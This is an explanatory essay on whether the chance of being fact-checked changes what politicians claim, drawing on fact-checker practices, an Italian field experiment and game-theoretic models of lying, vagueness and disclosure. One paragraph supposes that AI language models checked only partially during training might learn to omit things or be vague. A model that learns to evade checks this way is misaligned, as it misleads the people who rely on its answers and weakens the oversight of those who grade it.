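# Does the prospect of being fact-checked change what speakers claim?

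## What fact-checkers check, and how a speaker can respond

A political fact-check is a third party's published verdict on whether a specific claim is accurate. The third party is usually a small newsroom or nonprofit, and most of the claims it examines come from politicians. The practice is fairly young. Mattozzi, Nocito and Sobbrio note in *Fact-Checking Politicians* (2026) that more than 100 independent organizations were doing this work in over 50 countries by 2016, and that nine in ten of them had started after 2010. Ryan (2026), writing for the Duke Reporters' Lab, which tracks such projects, counted 437 active ones at the start of June 2026, down from 464 in 2024.

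Fact-checkers check only a small fraction of the claims that speakers make. If a fact-check only corrected the claim it concerns, its effect on public debate would be correspondingly small. But a speaker who believes that a check might come may speak differently all the time, so even sparse checking could improve claims that no checker reads. Nyhan and Reifler (2014), in *The Effect of Fact-checking on Elites*, call this the deterrent hypothesis. Deterrence here means that speakers make fewer false claims because they expect negative consequences if someone catches them. The prospect of checking is a speaker's belief that a future claim may be checked, as distinct from the experience of having been checked.

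### From claim to verdict

Fact-checkers usually identify a claim, gather evidence, assess whether the claim is true, and publish the result with their reasons. *Communication with Strategic Fact-Checking* (Levkun, 2022) lists these steps, following the journalism scholar Lucas Graves, who did fieldwork at three American fact-checking organizations.

Two organizations matter most for the research on deterrence. One is PolitiFact, an American site that began in 2007. According to *Principles of PolitiFact*, by its founder (Adair, 2013), a writer researches the claim and recommends a rating, and a panel of at least three editors then decides the rating. The editors put the burden of proof on the speaker and judge the claim by the information available when the speaker made it. The other is Pagella Politica, which has checked Italian politicians since 2012. According to *The editorial process*,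 by its editor-in-chief (Canepa, 2026), at least two colleagues should independently review each article. Its checkers weigh evidence partly by how close the source is to what was measured, so a national statistics office counts for more than a newspaper reporting the office's figures.

Both organizations summarize their findings with a rating on a scale. The table below lists the ratings from most to least accurate, and the two columns match only roughly.

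| PolitiFact | Pagella Politica |
|---|---|
| True: accurate, with nothing significant missing | *Vero* (completely true): accurate or correctly rounded, and verifiable in reliable sources |
| Mostly True: accurate, but needs clarification | *C'eri quasi* (almost true): slightly off, or mostly correct data with a distorted conclusion |
| Half True: partly accurate, but leaves out important details or context | *Nì* (half false): several facts at once, some of them wrong |
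| Mostly False: some truth, but ignores facts that would change the impression | *Pinocchio andante* (mostly false): a vague or overly general starting point, then wrong conclusions |
| False: not accurate | *Panzana pazzesca* (utterly false): an invention or complete distortion in support of a false thesis |
| Pants on Fire: inaccurate and ridiculous | no sixth grade |

A speaker who says nothing false can still be rated Half True on PolitiFact's scale, because the editors also consider what the speaker left out. The middle grades are also hard to apply, and Canepa concedes that telling Mostly True from Half True is not an exact science. Anyone counting "false claims" has to choose a cutoff on the scale. In slides on their Italian study, Mattozzi and colleagues treat *Nì* and everything below it as incorrect, which is a fairly strict cutoff.

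### Which claims checkers choose

According to Adair, PolitiFact's staff choose which claims to check by asking whether a statement rests on a verifiable fact, may leave a misleading impression, is significant, is likely to be repeated by others, and would make a typical person wonder if it is true. They do not check opinions, and they allow some license for hyperbole.

A claim is verifiable if it is specific enough for evidence to show it true or false. Mattozzi and colleagues give two examples from the Italian member of parliament Fabio Rampelli, one day apart in April 2021. Rampelli said that the airline Alitalia's brand was worth a billion euros. Pagella Politica could check that, and rated it mostly false because estimates were about 50 to 70 million. The day before, Rampelli had called most of the government's Covid measures ineffective for health and deadly for the economy, which the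 researchers class as uncheckable. Most political statements seem to be uncheckable too. Across their three datasets, Mattozzi and colleagues collected 62,918 statements by politicians and classed 2,257 of them, under 4 percent, as verifiable. Of those, 448 were incorrect.

Fact-checkers' limited capacity further narrows what they check. Pagella Politica reported publishing about ten fact-checking articles a week when Attivissimo (2023) assessed it, in *Pagella Politica*, for the International Fact-Checking Network, the field's standards body.

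Checkers choose statements they expect to be wrong. Smart Politics (2011), a blog critical of PolitiFact's selection, quotes Adair telling a television interviewer in 2009 that if the staff think an official is wrong, they will check the statement. According to PolitiFact's *The Principles of the Truth-O-Meter*, a later version of its rules, the staff more often check the party in power and people who repeatedly make attention-getting or misleading statements. The published ratings are consistent with this selection. Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023) found in *“Fact-checking” fact checkers* that only 10.95 percent of PolitiFact's articles ended in True or Mostly True, against 28.65 percent at Snopes, a site known for checking rumors. Because checkers select statements this way, such figures don't measure how often politicians tell the truth.

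The check probability, *p*, is the chance that a checker examines a given claim. If checkers favor statements that sound wrong, *p* is higher for false claims than for true ones, at least when the falsehood is noticeable. The average *p* across all claims then understates a liar's risk of being checked.

Some speakers are also far more likely to be checked than others. Greene, Pisharody and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checks focus on famous politicians, not partisans*, counted PolitiFact's checks of every member of the US Congress from 2018 to 2021. Most members received none, and a fifth of the members received 90 percent of the total. The average was 0.379 checks per member per year. Party leaders received about two more a year than otherwise similar colleagues, while party membership made no detectable difference. Senator Bernie Sanders received more checks than all the members from 22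 states combined. PolitiFact had checked Donald Trump 1,124 times by October 2025, according to a PolitiFact figure that Graham (2025) quotes in a hostile column, *When ‘Fact-Checkers’ Are Weaponized Partisan Public Relations*. A theory of how speakers respond to a small chance of being checked therefore fits an ordinary member of Congress better than a president.

### How far checkers agree

Fact-checkers can differ over which claims to examine and over the verdict. They usually examine few of the same claims. *Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018) compared PolitiFact with the Washington Post's Fact Checker on the 2016 presidential candidates and found that both had examined only one statement in ten. The Wikipedia article *Fact checking* lists 1,178 checks by PolitiFact, 325 by the Post, and 77 statements in common, which is about a quarter of the Post's checks and a fifteenth of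 PolitiFact's. The overlap is larger for a closely watched speaker. *Cross-Checking Journalistic Fact-Checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) found that the Post had also covered 77.4 percent of PolitiFact's checks of President Trump's false and misleading statements.

The literature on whether fact-checkers reach the same verdicts is probably less divided than it looks. Of the 77 statements in Lim's study that both fact-checkers rated, 49 received identical ratings and another 22 received close ones. Agreement is therefore 64 percent, or 92 percent if close ratings count. Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017) reprinted the abstract of an early draft, which reported a Cohen's kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and described this as much too low for social-science coding. The published article is more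 favorable, reporting that the two checkers agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, and less well on statements in the ambiguous range between them.

Other studies have found mixed evidence on whether fact-checkers agree. As Lee and colleagues summarize them, Michelle Amazeen's papers of 2015 and 2016 found consistent verdicts on political advertisements from the 2008 and 2012 presidential campaigns, while Morgan Marietta and colleagues found in 2015 that three checkers agreed about the existence of climate change but not about the national debt. All of these samples were small and hand-picked. Lee and colleagues automatically matched claims across more than 22,000 articles from Snopes and PolitiFact and found 749 matches, 521 of them with identical ratings. They read through the other 228 and attributed 98 to the two sites' different scales, 59 to a difference of focus,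 57 to claims that were not quite the same, and 13 to timing, which left one genuine contradiction.

That last number is reassuring about the checkers' competence, but it doesn't reflect differences that a politician would notice, such as the one between False and Mostly False. If a claim is checked, the speaker can predict the verdict more confidently when the claim is a flat falsehood than when it stretches a truth or leaves out its context.

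### Existence, reminder and experience

People who ask whether fact-checking "works" on politicians may mean any of three comparisons, and evidence on one does not settle the other two.

The broadest comparison is between a world with fact-checkers and a world without them. It matters most for judging fact-checking as a whole, and it is the hardest to make. Nyhan and Reifler explain that comparing places that have checkers with places that lack them is unreliable, because checkers may set up where politicians already care about accuracy, which makes checking look effective when it is not, or where politicians are careless, which makes it look useless when it is not. Nyhan and Reifler could not randomize the activity of fact-checking organizations, and Mattozzi and colleagues call this comparison unfeasible, since every politician already faces the risk of a check. A laboratory experimenter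 can make the comparison by setting the chance of a check at zero for some players of a game and above zero for others, though the players risk a small payment rather than a career.

A reminder is much easier to randomize, because a researcher only has to send it. In 2012 Nyhan and Reifler divided 1,169 state legislators in nine US states into three groups. One group received letters about the damage a bad rating could do to a politician, another received letters about a study of accuracy that didn't mention fact-checking, and the third received nothing. Reminders like these make an existing threat more vivid. If the legislators already had the threat well in mind, the letters would change nothing, even if the existence of fact-checkers was restraining all of them.

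The remaining comparison concerns speakers who have just been checked. Researchers can randomize who gets checked if a fact-checking organization cooperates, as Mattozzi and colleagues did with Pagella Politica in 2021. Each week for ten weeks, they drew one politician at random from those in a group of 55 who had made an incorrect statement the week before. They then drew one of that politician's incorrect statements, and Pagella Politica checked it and published the result. They also advertised a video about each check on popular websites and social media, targeting the two postal districts around the Italian parliament, so that the other politicians would have checking in mind too. They therefore measured the effect of a published check beyond that of a general awareness of checkers.

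In that design, the researchers never drew the same politician twice, and Pagella Politica had agreed to check politicians in the group only when they were drawn. After one check, a politician therefore had no chance of being checked again by Pagella Politica until the study ended. But the arrangement was not disclosed, so the politician had no way of knowing this. If the prospect of checking deters anyone, it does so through what the speaker believes *p* to be, whatever its actual value.

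### Four ways to respond

Suppose a health minister has been telling audiences that the waiting list for surgery has fallen by 30 percent. The official figure is 8 percent, although the list for hip operations did fall by 30 percent. The minister now starts to think that a fact-checker may be listening.

| Response | What the minister says next | What a checker can do |
|---|---|---|
| True claim | "The waiting list for surgery has fallen by 8 percent." | Rate it true |
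| Saying less | Nothing about waiting lists (silence), or "The waiting list for hip operations has fallen by 30 percent" (omission) | Nothing about silence; at most, fault the omission for missing context |
| Vague claim | "Patients are getting the care they need much sooner." | Usually decline to rate it |
| No change | "The waiting list for surgery has fallen by 30 percent." | Rate it false, if the checker picks it |

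An omission leaves out unfavorable information without stating anything false. A vague claim is too imprecise, subjective or hedged for a checker to rule false. A speaker makes a substitution by replacing a checkable falsehood with silence, an omission or a vague claim rather than a true claim.

Some of these escapes are safer than others. Silence leaves a checker with nothing to rate, and Levkun's formal model of checking includes this. Under the scale above, PolitiFact can still rate a statement Half True for an omission, and Pagella Politica's *Pinocchio andante* covers some vague statements when the speaker draws a wrong conclusion from them. But checkers first have to choose which statements to rate, and they tend to reject vague ones as unverifiable.

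Correcting a false claim is clearly better for the public than dropping it or making it too vague to check, but a count of false claims cannot distinguish these responses. Suppose a minister makes ten verifiable claims in a week, three of them false. If the minister corrects the three, ten verifiable claims remain, all true. If the minister drops them, seven remain. If the minister makes them too vague to check, there are still ten statements, but only seven are verifiable. In every case, both the number of false claims and their share of the verifiable claims fall to zero.

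A researcher who wants to separate these cases must also count true claims and the total number of statements. Mattozzi and colleagues did this and found that speakers replaced false claims with silence and unverifiable statements, but did not make more true claims. Even in a full count, the minister's remark about hip operations would appear as just another true claim. Counting published ratings is cruder still, because a politician may get fewer bad ratings in a year when the checkers were busy with other people.

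The same question arises for AI language models, because people and automated graders check only some of what the models write, in everyday use and during training. A model that learns from those checks might become more accurate, or it might learn to leave things out or be vague.

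## Models of when a small chance of being checked deters a false claim

In the simplest model of deterrence, a false claim is worth *g* to the speaker, in votes or money, and the speaker loses *L* if a checker exposes it. If the probability of a check is *p*, the expected loss is *pL*, and the speaker gains on average from the false claim when *g* is greater than *pL*. Kartik (2008) notes in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* that random tax audits deter cheating in the same way, citing work by Allingham and Sandmo from 1972.

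This condition is hard to meet when few claims are checked. At a *p* of 1 percent, *L* must be more than 100 times *g* for honesty to be the better choice, and at 2 percent more than 50 times. If the health minister's false figure for waiting lists wins 200 votes, exposure would have to lose the minister more than 20,000 votes at 1 percent, or 10,000 at 2 percent. If exposure also cancels the original gain, the multiples fall slightly, to 99 and 49.

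The *p* in this rule is the speaker's own estimate. Someone who faces a true risk of 1 percent but believes it is 5 percent will stop lying once *L* exceeds 20 times *g*. A reminder that moves the estimate from 1 to 2 percent halves the loss needed for deterrence, even if nobody does any more checking. Speakers have little to base their estimate on. *Cheap Talk with Costly Verification* (Shaver 2025) gives the example of Vice President Mike Pence, who blamed rising Covid-19 cases on increased testing without knowing which reporters, or how many, would check the statement.

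The gain *g* is measured against the speaker's best alternative, which may be silence or a vague claim. A large enough *pL* therefore deters the false claim but does not guarantee that the speaker will make a true one.

### When the checker also chooses

So far *p* has been fixed, but a checker decides what to check partly by how much lying it expects. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) describes the general problem of an inspector who wants to deter another party from breaking rules, and to detect violations quickly if deterrence fails. Mathematicians have applied such games to arms control and to tax and fare evasion.

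Suppose that a check costs the checker 1 unit and that exposing a falsehood is worth 10. If speakers never lied, the checker would stop checking, and speakers would then start to lie. If they always lied, the checker would check every claim, and they would stop. In the only stable outcome, both sides randomize, each at a rate that leaves the other indifferent. The checker is indifferent between checking and not checking when one claim in ten is false, because a check then earns 10 × 0.1 = 1 on average, which equals its cost. The speaker is indifferent between lying and telling the truth when the chance of a check is *p* = *g*/*L*, which is 2 percent if *L* is 50 times *g*.

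If the penalty doubles, the checker needs to check only 1 percent of claims to keep the speaker indifferent, so *p* falls by half, but the share of false claims stays at one in ten. Halving the cost of a check would halve that share.

This result changes if the checker can commit to a checking rate in advance, which Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) call leadership in *Inspection games*. If the checker credibly announces a rate just above 2 percent, speakers no longer gain from lying and stop entirely. All of its checks then confirm true claims. A newsroom that picks statements because they sound wrong, as PolitiFact's does, has not made this commitment.

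Shaver's model applies the same reasoning to speech, with the audience deciding whether to pay for a check. As the cost of checking approaches zero, the audience checks almost every claim, yet the speakers with the worst facts to hide still lie. The audience would think the worst of them if they told the truth, and it can think no worse of them if a check exposes the lie. In the inspection game above, by contrast, the lying rate shrinks toward zero as that cost falls, because exposed liars also suffer the penalty *L*.

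### Why better detection can mean more lies

In *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection*, Min and Ederer (2025) conclude that the speaker lies more as detection improves, the opposite of what the deterrent hypothesis predicts. In their model, a speaker knows whether a proposal is good or bad for a listener and wants the listener to accept it either way. They give the example of politicians who always want a war, facing voters who want only the wars that are good for them.

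The prior is the probability that the proposal is good before anyone speaks. The receiver accepts the proposal if, after hearing the sender, they put that probability at or above *t*, the action threshold. Before the receiver decides, a detector flags a false claim with probability *q* and never flags a true one. When checks are always conclusive, *q* is the probability that a false claim is checked.

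If the prior is 0.3 and *t* is 0.5, then 30 of every 100 proposals are good, and a receiver with no information from the sender would reject them all. An honest sender would get the 30 good ones accepted. A sender who also calls 30 of the 70 bad ones good would get 60 accepted, because a proposal called good then has a 50% chance of being good, which is just enough for the receiver to accept it.

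If a detector with *q* = 0.2 is added and the sender still lies about 30 bad proposals, the detector catches 6 of the lies and misses 24. An unflagged "good" is now correct 30 times out of 54, or 56 percent of the time, which is more than the receiver needs. Because the absence of a flag makes the claim more credible, the sender can lie about 37.5 bad proposals on average, so that 30 lies again get through.

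In general, the sender calls a share (1 − *q̄*)/(1 − *q*) of bad proposals good, where *q* is the detection probability and *q̄* is the value of *q* at which the sender lies about every bad proposal. If the prior is *μ*, *q̄* equals 1 − *μ*(1 − *t*)/(*t*(1 − *μ*)), or about 0.57 in this example.

| Detection probability *q* | Bad proposals called good, out of 70 | Lies detected | Lies undetected | Proposals accepted, out of 100 |
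|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 (43%) | 0 | 30 | 60 |
| 0.2 | 37.5 (54%) | 7.5 | 30 | 60 |
| 0.4 | 50 (71%) | 20 | 30 | 60 |
| 0.57 | 70 (100%) | 40 | 30 | 60 |

In every row, the receiver decides correctly 70 times out of 100, which is no better than rejecting every claim without hearing it. A fact-checker who counted exposed lies would see the count rise from 0 to 40 and might mistake that for success.

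Beyond 0.57, the sender has no more bad proposals to lie about, and better detection starts to help the receiver. At *q* = 0.8, the sender gets about 47 acceptances and the receiver is right about 83 times. The sender also begins to call good proposals bad, more than half the time at *q* = 0.8, because a flag on "bad" proves the proposal is good. A politician seems unlikely to do this. It happens in the model because there are only two possible states of the world, so exposing a lie reveals the truth.

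With three or more states, Min and Ederer prove that even a perfect lie detector need not hurt the sender or help the receiver. Flagging a claim as a lie rules out one state but leaves at least two others. If a sender describes both excellent and terrible proposals as middling, every such claim is a lie, so the receiver cannot tell from a flag which kind of proposal it is. False alarms hurt the sender because they cast doubt on true claims, but the receiver still gains nothing if detection is weak and false alarms are rare.

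Min and Ederer motivate their model with the example of Donald Trump, whose rate of false claims rose as scrutiny of him increased. This pattern fits the model but is weak evidence for it, because checkers also pay more attention to people who say more false things. Economists have since tested the idea in the laboratory, where they can set *q*.

### What commitment does

The sender in this model fixes a lying rate in advance, the receiver knows the rate, and the sender sticks to it even when one more lie would help. Economists call this commitment. A party with a settled and well-known habit of exaggerating might come close to it. Without commitment, the sender in the example would call every bad proposal good, because the receiver accepts any unflagged "good". The receiver would realize this and, at low *q*, stop relying on the sender's claims.

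Min and Ederer also study intermediate cases, where the commitment binds only with some probability and the sender is otherwise free to say anything. In the example, their main result holds at a detection probability of *q* = 0.2 if the commitment binds at least 46 percent of the time, and at *q* = 0.4 if it binds at least 29 percent of the time. Better detection reduces the commitment that the sender needs in order to be believed.

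Better detection can therefore reduce the number of right decisions. In an example where the commitment binds 40 percent of the time, the receiver ignores unflagged claims when the chance of detection, *q*, is low, and learns only from flags. Right decisions rise from 70 to almost 79 out of 100 as *q* approaches 0.29. Above that point, an unflagged "good" is just credible enough to persuade the receiver. The sender exploits this, and right decisions drop back to 70.

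A committed sender may also respond by disclosing less. In *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification* (Lukyanov and Safaryan, 2025), the sender pays to give the public information, and each receiver can then pay to learn the truth. When checking becomes cheaper, more receivers discover good proposals on their own, and the sender may stop paying to inform them. In one case that satisfies the paper's conditions, with a prior of 0.2 and a *t* of 0.5, cutting the highest cost of a check from 0.83 to 0.5 raises the share of receivers who check from 24 to 40 percent. Wrong decisions also rise, from 8 to 12 percent, because the sender stops disclosing anything. The receivers are worse off even after counting what they save on checks. Odora (2025), in *The Model of Clickbait*, also finds conditions under which introducing fact-checking leaves the audience worse off.

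### When exposure alone keeps speakers honest

In other models, the sender decides what to say after seeing the facts instead of committing to a rule beforehand. These models predict that checking works better, especially when the two sides want similar things. *Lies and consequences* (Balbuzanov, 2019) shows that when interests partly align, full honesty can be an equilibrium, meaning that neither side gains by changing its behavior alone, even if the receiver detects fewer than half of all lies.

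For example, suppose the truth is a number between 0 and 1, such as the severity of an epidemic. The receiver wants to choose a level of caution equal to the truth, a health official wants it to be *b* higher, and each side's loss is the square of the distance from its preferred level. If the receiver believes every unflagged claim, the official can get exactly the preferred level by exaggerating by *b*. But if the detector flags the claim, the receiver can jump to whichever end of the scale is farther from the claim, so the official risks a large loss for a small gain. Rare checks can therefore sustain honesty when the two sides nearly agree. For small *q*, full honesty is an equilibrium as long as *b* is at most half the square root of *q*(1 − *q*), which is 0.07 when *q* is 2 percent and 0.05 when *q* is 1 percent.

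This result has limits. The receiver reacts severely to lies that nobody tells in this equilibrium, so the receiver never learns from experience whether that reaction makes sense. Levkun attributes the result to the receiver's freedom to tailor the punishment to the claim, and voters may not punish anyone so precisely. The model can also have less honest equilibria, and it does not determine which equilibrium people will reach.

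A higher chance of detection can even eliminate the honest equilibrium. Balbuzanov finds that if speakers must make precise claims, full honesty is possible only when the probability of detection is in a middle range or detection is certain. In the epidemic example, when detection is very likely but not certain, some officials would lie to provoke the jump. Allowing vague claims removes this problem at high detection probabilities.

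Wioletta Dziuda and Christian Salas (2018) studied the harder case in which the sender and the receiver have no common interest. Levkun summarizes their results as follows: senders with bad facts lie, at least some with good facts tell the truth, and the receiver always learns more when lies are more likely to be detected. Min and Ederer point out that to get a single prediction, Dziuda and Salas needed extra assumptions about how receivers interpret unexpected claims.

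In such models, a small chance of being checked can deter a false claim because voters assume that an exposed liar has the worst possible record. Suppose ministers have records worth 0, 0.6 or 1, in equal numbers. Each wants the highest possible rating from voters, who rate a minister at the average record of all ministers who look the same to them. Ministers with a record of 0 always lie, usually by claiming 1. If the chance that a lie is exposed, *q*, is 0.3, voters rate any minister with an unflagged claim of 0.6 or 1 at about 0.59, and an exposed liar at 0. A minister with a record of 0.6 therefore gets 0.59 for certain by telling the truth, but only 0.41 on average by claiming 1. Shaver finds a similar deterrent effect on speakers with middling facts when the audience has to pay for its checks.

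In this example the middling minister stays honest even when *q* is 1 percent, because claiming 1 earns no better rating than claiming 0.6. But voters then rate unflagged claims at 0.535, compared with 0.533 if they ignored all claims. They learn almost nothing from such rare checks because the worst ministers still lie and are almost never caught.

### Costs that grow with the lie

Kartik's model adds a direct penalty for lying, which can represent the expected punishment from random checks, the trouble of faking evidence, or a dislike of dishonesty. The penalty grows faster than the lie does, so a small exaggeration carries little penalty compared with a large one.

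Almost every speaker in this model exaggerates. Listeners expect it and discount what they hear, so a speaker who told the plain truth would seem worse than he is. Kartik compares these speakers to stock analysts, who tend to inflate their recommendations when their firms do business with the companies they rate. Listeners can work out the truth from the exaggerated claims of speakers with poor or middling facts, but they can't tell apart the speakers with the best facts, whose claims are all at the top of the scale. Claims get closer to the truth as the cost of lying rises, and become extremely inflated as it falls toward zero, with more speakers making claims at the top of the scale.

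Deterrence is a matter of degree when speakers can choose how much to exaggerate, unlike in the simple rule, where they either lie or don't. Suppose that an exaggeration of size *x* brings the speaker a benefit of *gx* and an expected penalty of *pLx*². The speaker's best choice is *x* = *g*/(2*pL*). Doubling either *p* or *L* halves the exaggeration but doesn't eliminate it. A study that counted only flat falsehoods could miss this improvement, because speakers would be moving from large distortions to small ones.

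### A checker with its own agenda

The models above treat the checker as a machine or a neutral inspector. Levkun instead models a checker that has its own goals and chooses how often to check each type of claim. The checker may want the receiver to decide well, the sender's proposal to succeed, or the proposal to fail. Checks cost money and sometimes fail to reach a verdict, and a successful check can confirm a true claim as well as expose a false one.

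Any of these checkers does best to check as much as it can when checking costs less than some cutoff, and not to check at all when it costs more. The cutoff depends on the checker's motives and on what the audience would do if it heard nothing. If the audience is skeptical and would otherwise say no, a checker hostile to the sender never checks, because it gets the rejection it wants without checking. A checker who favors the sender has good reason to check, since only a verdict of "true" will win the audience over. If the audience is favorable, the hostile checker has good reason to check and the friendly one never does.

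A partisan checker can serve the audience better than a neutral one. Suppose the skeptical audience needs a probability of 0.5 to say yes and a fifth of checks fail. By Levkun's formula, a checker who shares the audience's goals checks only if a check costs less than 0.2, while one who favors the sender checks whenever it costs less than 0.4. Levkun concedes that the comparison depends on how one scales the two checkers' payoffs, so this example shows that the result is possible but is weak evidence of how actual partisan checkers behave.

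Adding a second checker may reduce the total amount of checking, because each hopes the other will do the work. If two neutral checkers face a cost of 0.15 in the same example, then in one equilibrium they together reach a verdict on 44 percent of the relevant claims, compared with 80 percent for one checker alone. In other equilibria, one of the two does all the checking. Levkun suggests that the temptation to leave the work to the other may lead checkers to divide it between them, which would help explain why PolitiFact and the Washington Post examined so few of the same statements.

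In Levkun's model, more checking helps a skeptical audience but doesn't stop the lies. As long as checks sometimes fail, a sender with bad facts keeps making the same claims as one with good facts, because the audience would reject an honest admission anyway. The benefit comes from the verdicts themselves, so infrequent checking helps the audience only a little.

### Which assumption decides

The most important of several differences between the models is whether a speaker who is caught is penalized beyond the failure of that particular claim. Min and Ederer assume no further penalty, and they acknowledge that a direct penalty for detection would largely work against their result.

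Adding a penalty for detected lies to their example changes the result. If an accepted proposal is worth 1 to the sender and each detected lie carries a penalty of *L*, a lie about a bad proposal earns 1 with probability 1 − *q* and loses *L* with probability *q*. The sender therefore gains from lying as long as 1 − *q* is greater than *qL*. While that holds, the sender still lies as often as the receiver will tolerate, and lying rises with *q* as in the table. Once *q* passes 1/(1 + *L*), the sender stops lying completely. If *L* is 4, lying rises from 43 percent of bad proposals to 54 percent as *q* rises to 20 percent, and then falls to zero. For lying to stop once *q* passes 2 percent, *L* must be 49.

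That is the same multiple as in the simple rule. While the penalty is still too small, a committed sender lies more as checking increases, but an uncommitted one may not change at all. Partly shared interests can replace an outside penalty, because a sender who cares what the receiver decides is worse off when the receiver reacts badly to a lie.

Whether infrequent fact-checking deters politicians depends largely on how much they think a bad verdict would hurt them. Min and Ederer cite a 2020 study by Nyhan, Porter, Reifler and Wood, which found that fact-checks had minimal effects on how people evaluated candidates or intended to vote. If politicians expect voters to react that little, a 1 or 2 percent chance of being checked should not deter them, unless they fear a reaction from someone else.

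## Models in which the speaker can be vague or silent

The simple rule compares a false claim with a single alternative, but a speaker who gives up a falsehood can usually choose between telling the truth and being vague. Suppose, with invented payoffs, that the health minister gains 10 from the false figure for waiting lists, 6 from the vague remark that patients are getting care much sooner, and 4 from the true figure. The minister loses 100 if checkers expose the false figure, and they never fault the vague remark or the true figure.

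The false figure is worth 10 − 100*p* on average, so the minister switches to the vague remark once *p* passes 4 percent. Raising *p* or the loss from exposure further will not make the minister give the true figure, even if checkers examine every claim, because the vague remark is worth more than the truth and neither carries any risk.

The minister will tell the truth only if voters value the vague remark less than the true figure. The last column of the table shows the case where they discount the vague remark from 6 to 3.

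| Check probability *p* | Value of the false figure | Best choice if vagueness is worth 6 | Best choice if vagueness is worth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8 | False figure | False figure |
| 5% | 5 | Vague remark | False figure |
| 8% | 2 | Vague remark | True figure |

When *p* is 5 percent, the voters' skepticism makes matters worse, because the minister goes back to lying instead of making a vague remark. Discounting vague remarks leads the minister to tell the truth only when *p* is above 6 percent, where lying is already worse for the minister than honesty. This matters because Mattozzi and colleagues found that Italian politicians turned to silence and unverifiable statements after a published check.

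### Why silence can give bad news away

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman 1981) makes the classic argument that rational listeners will assume the worst that a vague claim allows. In its example, a seller has boxes that hold up to 100 apples. He knows how many apples are in each box and can say as little as he likes, but he cannot lie, because buyers can count the apples afterwards and hold him to a guarantee. If he says that a box holds at least six apples, buyers conclude that it holds exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the exact number.

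Sellers with the best products reveal their quality, which lowers the average quality among sellers who stay silent. The best of the remaining sellers then want to reveal theirs too, and so on down to the worst. Economists call this unraveling.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same conclusion about a salesman who can conceal any of several pieces of data but cannot misreport them. If buyers can tell that he is withholding something, they assume that it is very unfavorable, so he does best to disclose everything. By this argument, the health minister would gain nothing from mentioning only hip operations, because voters would notice the missing figure for surgery as a whole and assume the worst.

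"At least six apples" is imprecise, but a buyer can still prove it false. The minister's vague remark is more like another of Grossman's examples, a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which nobody can easily verify because it is unclear what "best" means. Grossman argues that buyers would treat a claim the seller won't guarantee as if the seller had said nothing, so where unraveling works, a seller gains no more from an unverifiable boast than from silence.

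Unraveling requires that speakers cannot lie. Kartik places this assumption at one extreme and models in which lying carries no direct penalty at the other. When few claims are checked, most speakers are probably closer to the second extreme. A speaker whose claims have a 2 percent chance of being checked can respond to skeptical listeners by inventing a number, as the minister does in the table.

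### When silence is safe

Speakers can also safely stay silent in models where nobody lies. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that unraveling stops partway if listeners cannot tell whether the speaker has any evidence to disclose, because a silent speaker with bad news can then be mistaken for one with no news.

Suppose ministers' records are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a quarter of ministers have no figures on their own performance. Those with figures publish them if their record is above 1/3 and otherwise stay silent. Half of the silent ministers then have no figures and an average record of 1/2, while the other half are hiding records that average 1/6. Voters rate a silent minister at the average of the two groups, 1/3, so everyone with a worse record gains by staying silent.

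If a share *h* of ministers have figures, those with records below √(1 − *h*)/(1 + √(1 − *h*)) hide their figures. Even when 99 percent of ministers have figures, the worst 9 percent of those who have them can stay silent. By this reasoning, silence should be riskiest on subjects such as hospital waiting lists, where everyone knows that official statistics exist.

Vagueness can also survive when listeners face a yes-or-no decision. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) studies a game in which the sender can name any set of possibilities that includes the true one. Suppose a minister's record is equally likely to be 0.2, 0.4 or 0.9, and voters will support anyone whose expected record is at least 0.5. If every minister says only that the record is between 0.2 and 0.9, voters expect 0.5 and support them all. A minister with a record of 0.9 has no reason to be more specific, since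 the vote is already won. Grossman's seller, by contrast, earns more for every additional apple that buyers believe is in the box. Full disclosure is also an equilibrium in the voting example, and the model does not determine which equilibrium will occur.

### Vague claims from speakers with middling facts

In *Cheap talk and Lie detection* (Sadakane and Tam, 2022), the sender can lie, tell the truth or be vague, and the receiver decides which claims to check. The sender's record is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The sender wants the highest possible rating, while the receiver wants the rating to match the record and loses the square of the difference between them. Checking a claim reduces the receiver's payoff by *c* and reveals only whether the claim is true.

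A check is worth more when the records of senders who make the same claim differ more. If a share *w* of these senders lie, and their average record is *d* below the truth-tellers' average, a check reduces the receiver's expected loss by *w*(1 − *w*)*d*². The receiver is willing to randomize between checking and not checking only if this reduction equals *c*.

Sadakane and Tam give an example in which *c* is 25/288, or about 0.087. Senders with records above 0.5 truthfully say so, and senders below 0.25 falsely make the same claim. Those in between say only that they are in between. The receiver rates a sender whose high claim goes unchecked at 0.54, an exposed liar at 0.125 and a sender in the middle at 0.375. If senders care about their average rating, the receiver checks 40 percent of the high claims. A sender in the middle who made the high claim would then have a 60 percent chance of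 getting 0.54 and a 40 percent chance of getting 0.125, for an average of 0.375, the same rating the vague claim gets.

In the equilibrium that is best for the receiver, senders with high records state them exactly. Each sender with a low record copies one of these precise claims, and those with the lowest records tell the biggest lies. Senders with middling records make a vague claim that the receiver never checks, but they could just as well stay silent.

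The width of the middle group is 2√*c*. Since *w*(1 − *w*) is never more than 1/4, checking claims to tell apart senders whose records differ by *d* cannot be worth the cost when *d* is less than 2√*c*. The table gives the size of each group at different costs. For comparison, a receiver who learned nothing would have an average loss of 0.083.

| Cost of a check *c* | Senders who lie | Senders who are vague | Senders who are precise and truthful | Receiver's average loss, including checks |
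|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 3% | 10% | 87% | 0.002 |
| 0.01 | 5% | 20% | 75% | 0.009 |
| 0.04 | 7% | 40% | 53% | 0.029 |
| 0.16 | 6% | 80% | 14% | 0.075 |

Cheaper checks thus reduce vagueness, and once a check costs 0.04 or less, lowering the cost further also reduces lying. In Min and Ederer's model, by contrast, the sender lies more as detection improves. Sadakane and Tam also find that the information from the checks is worth only as much as the checks cost, so the receiver's entire gain comes from deterring middling senders, who fear being taken for the worst.

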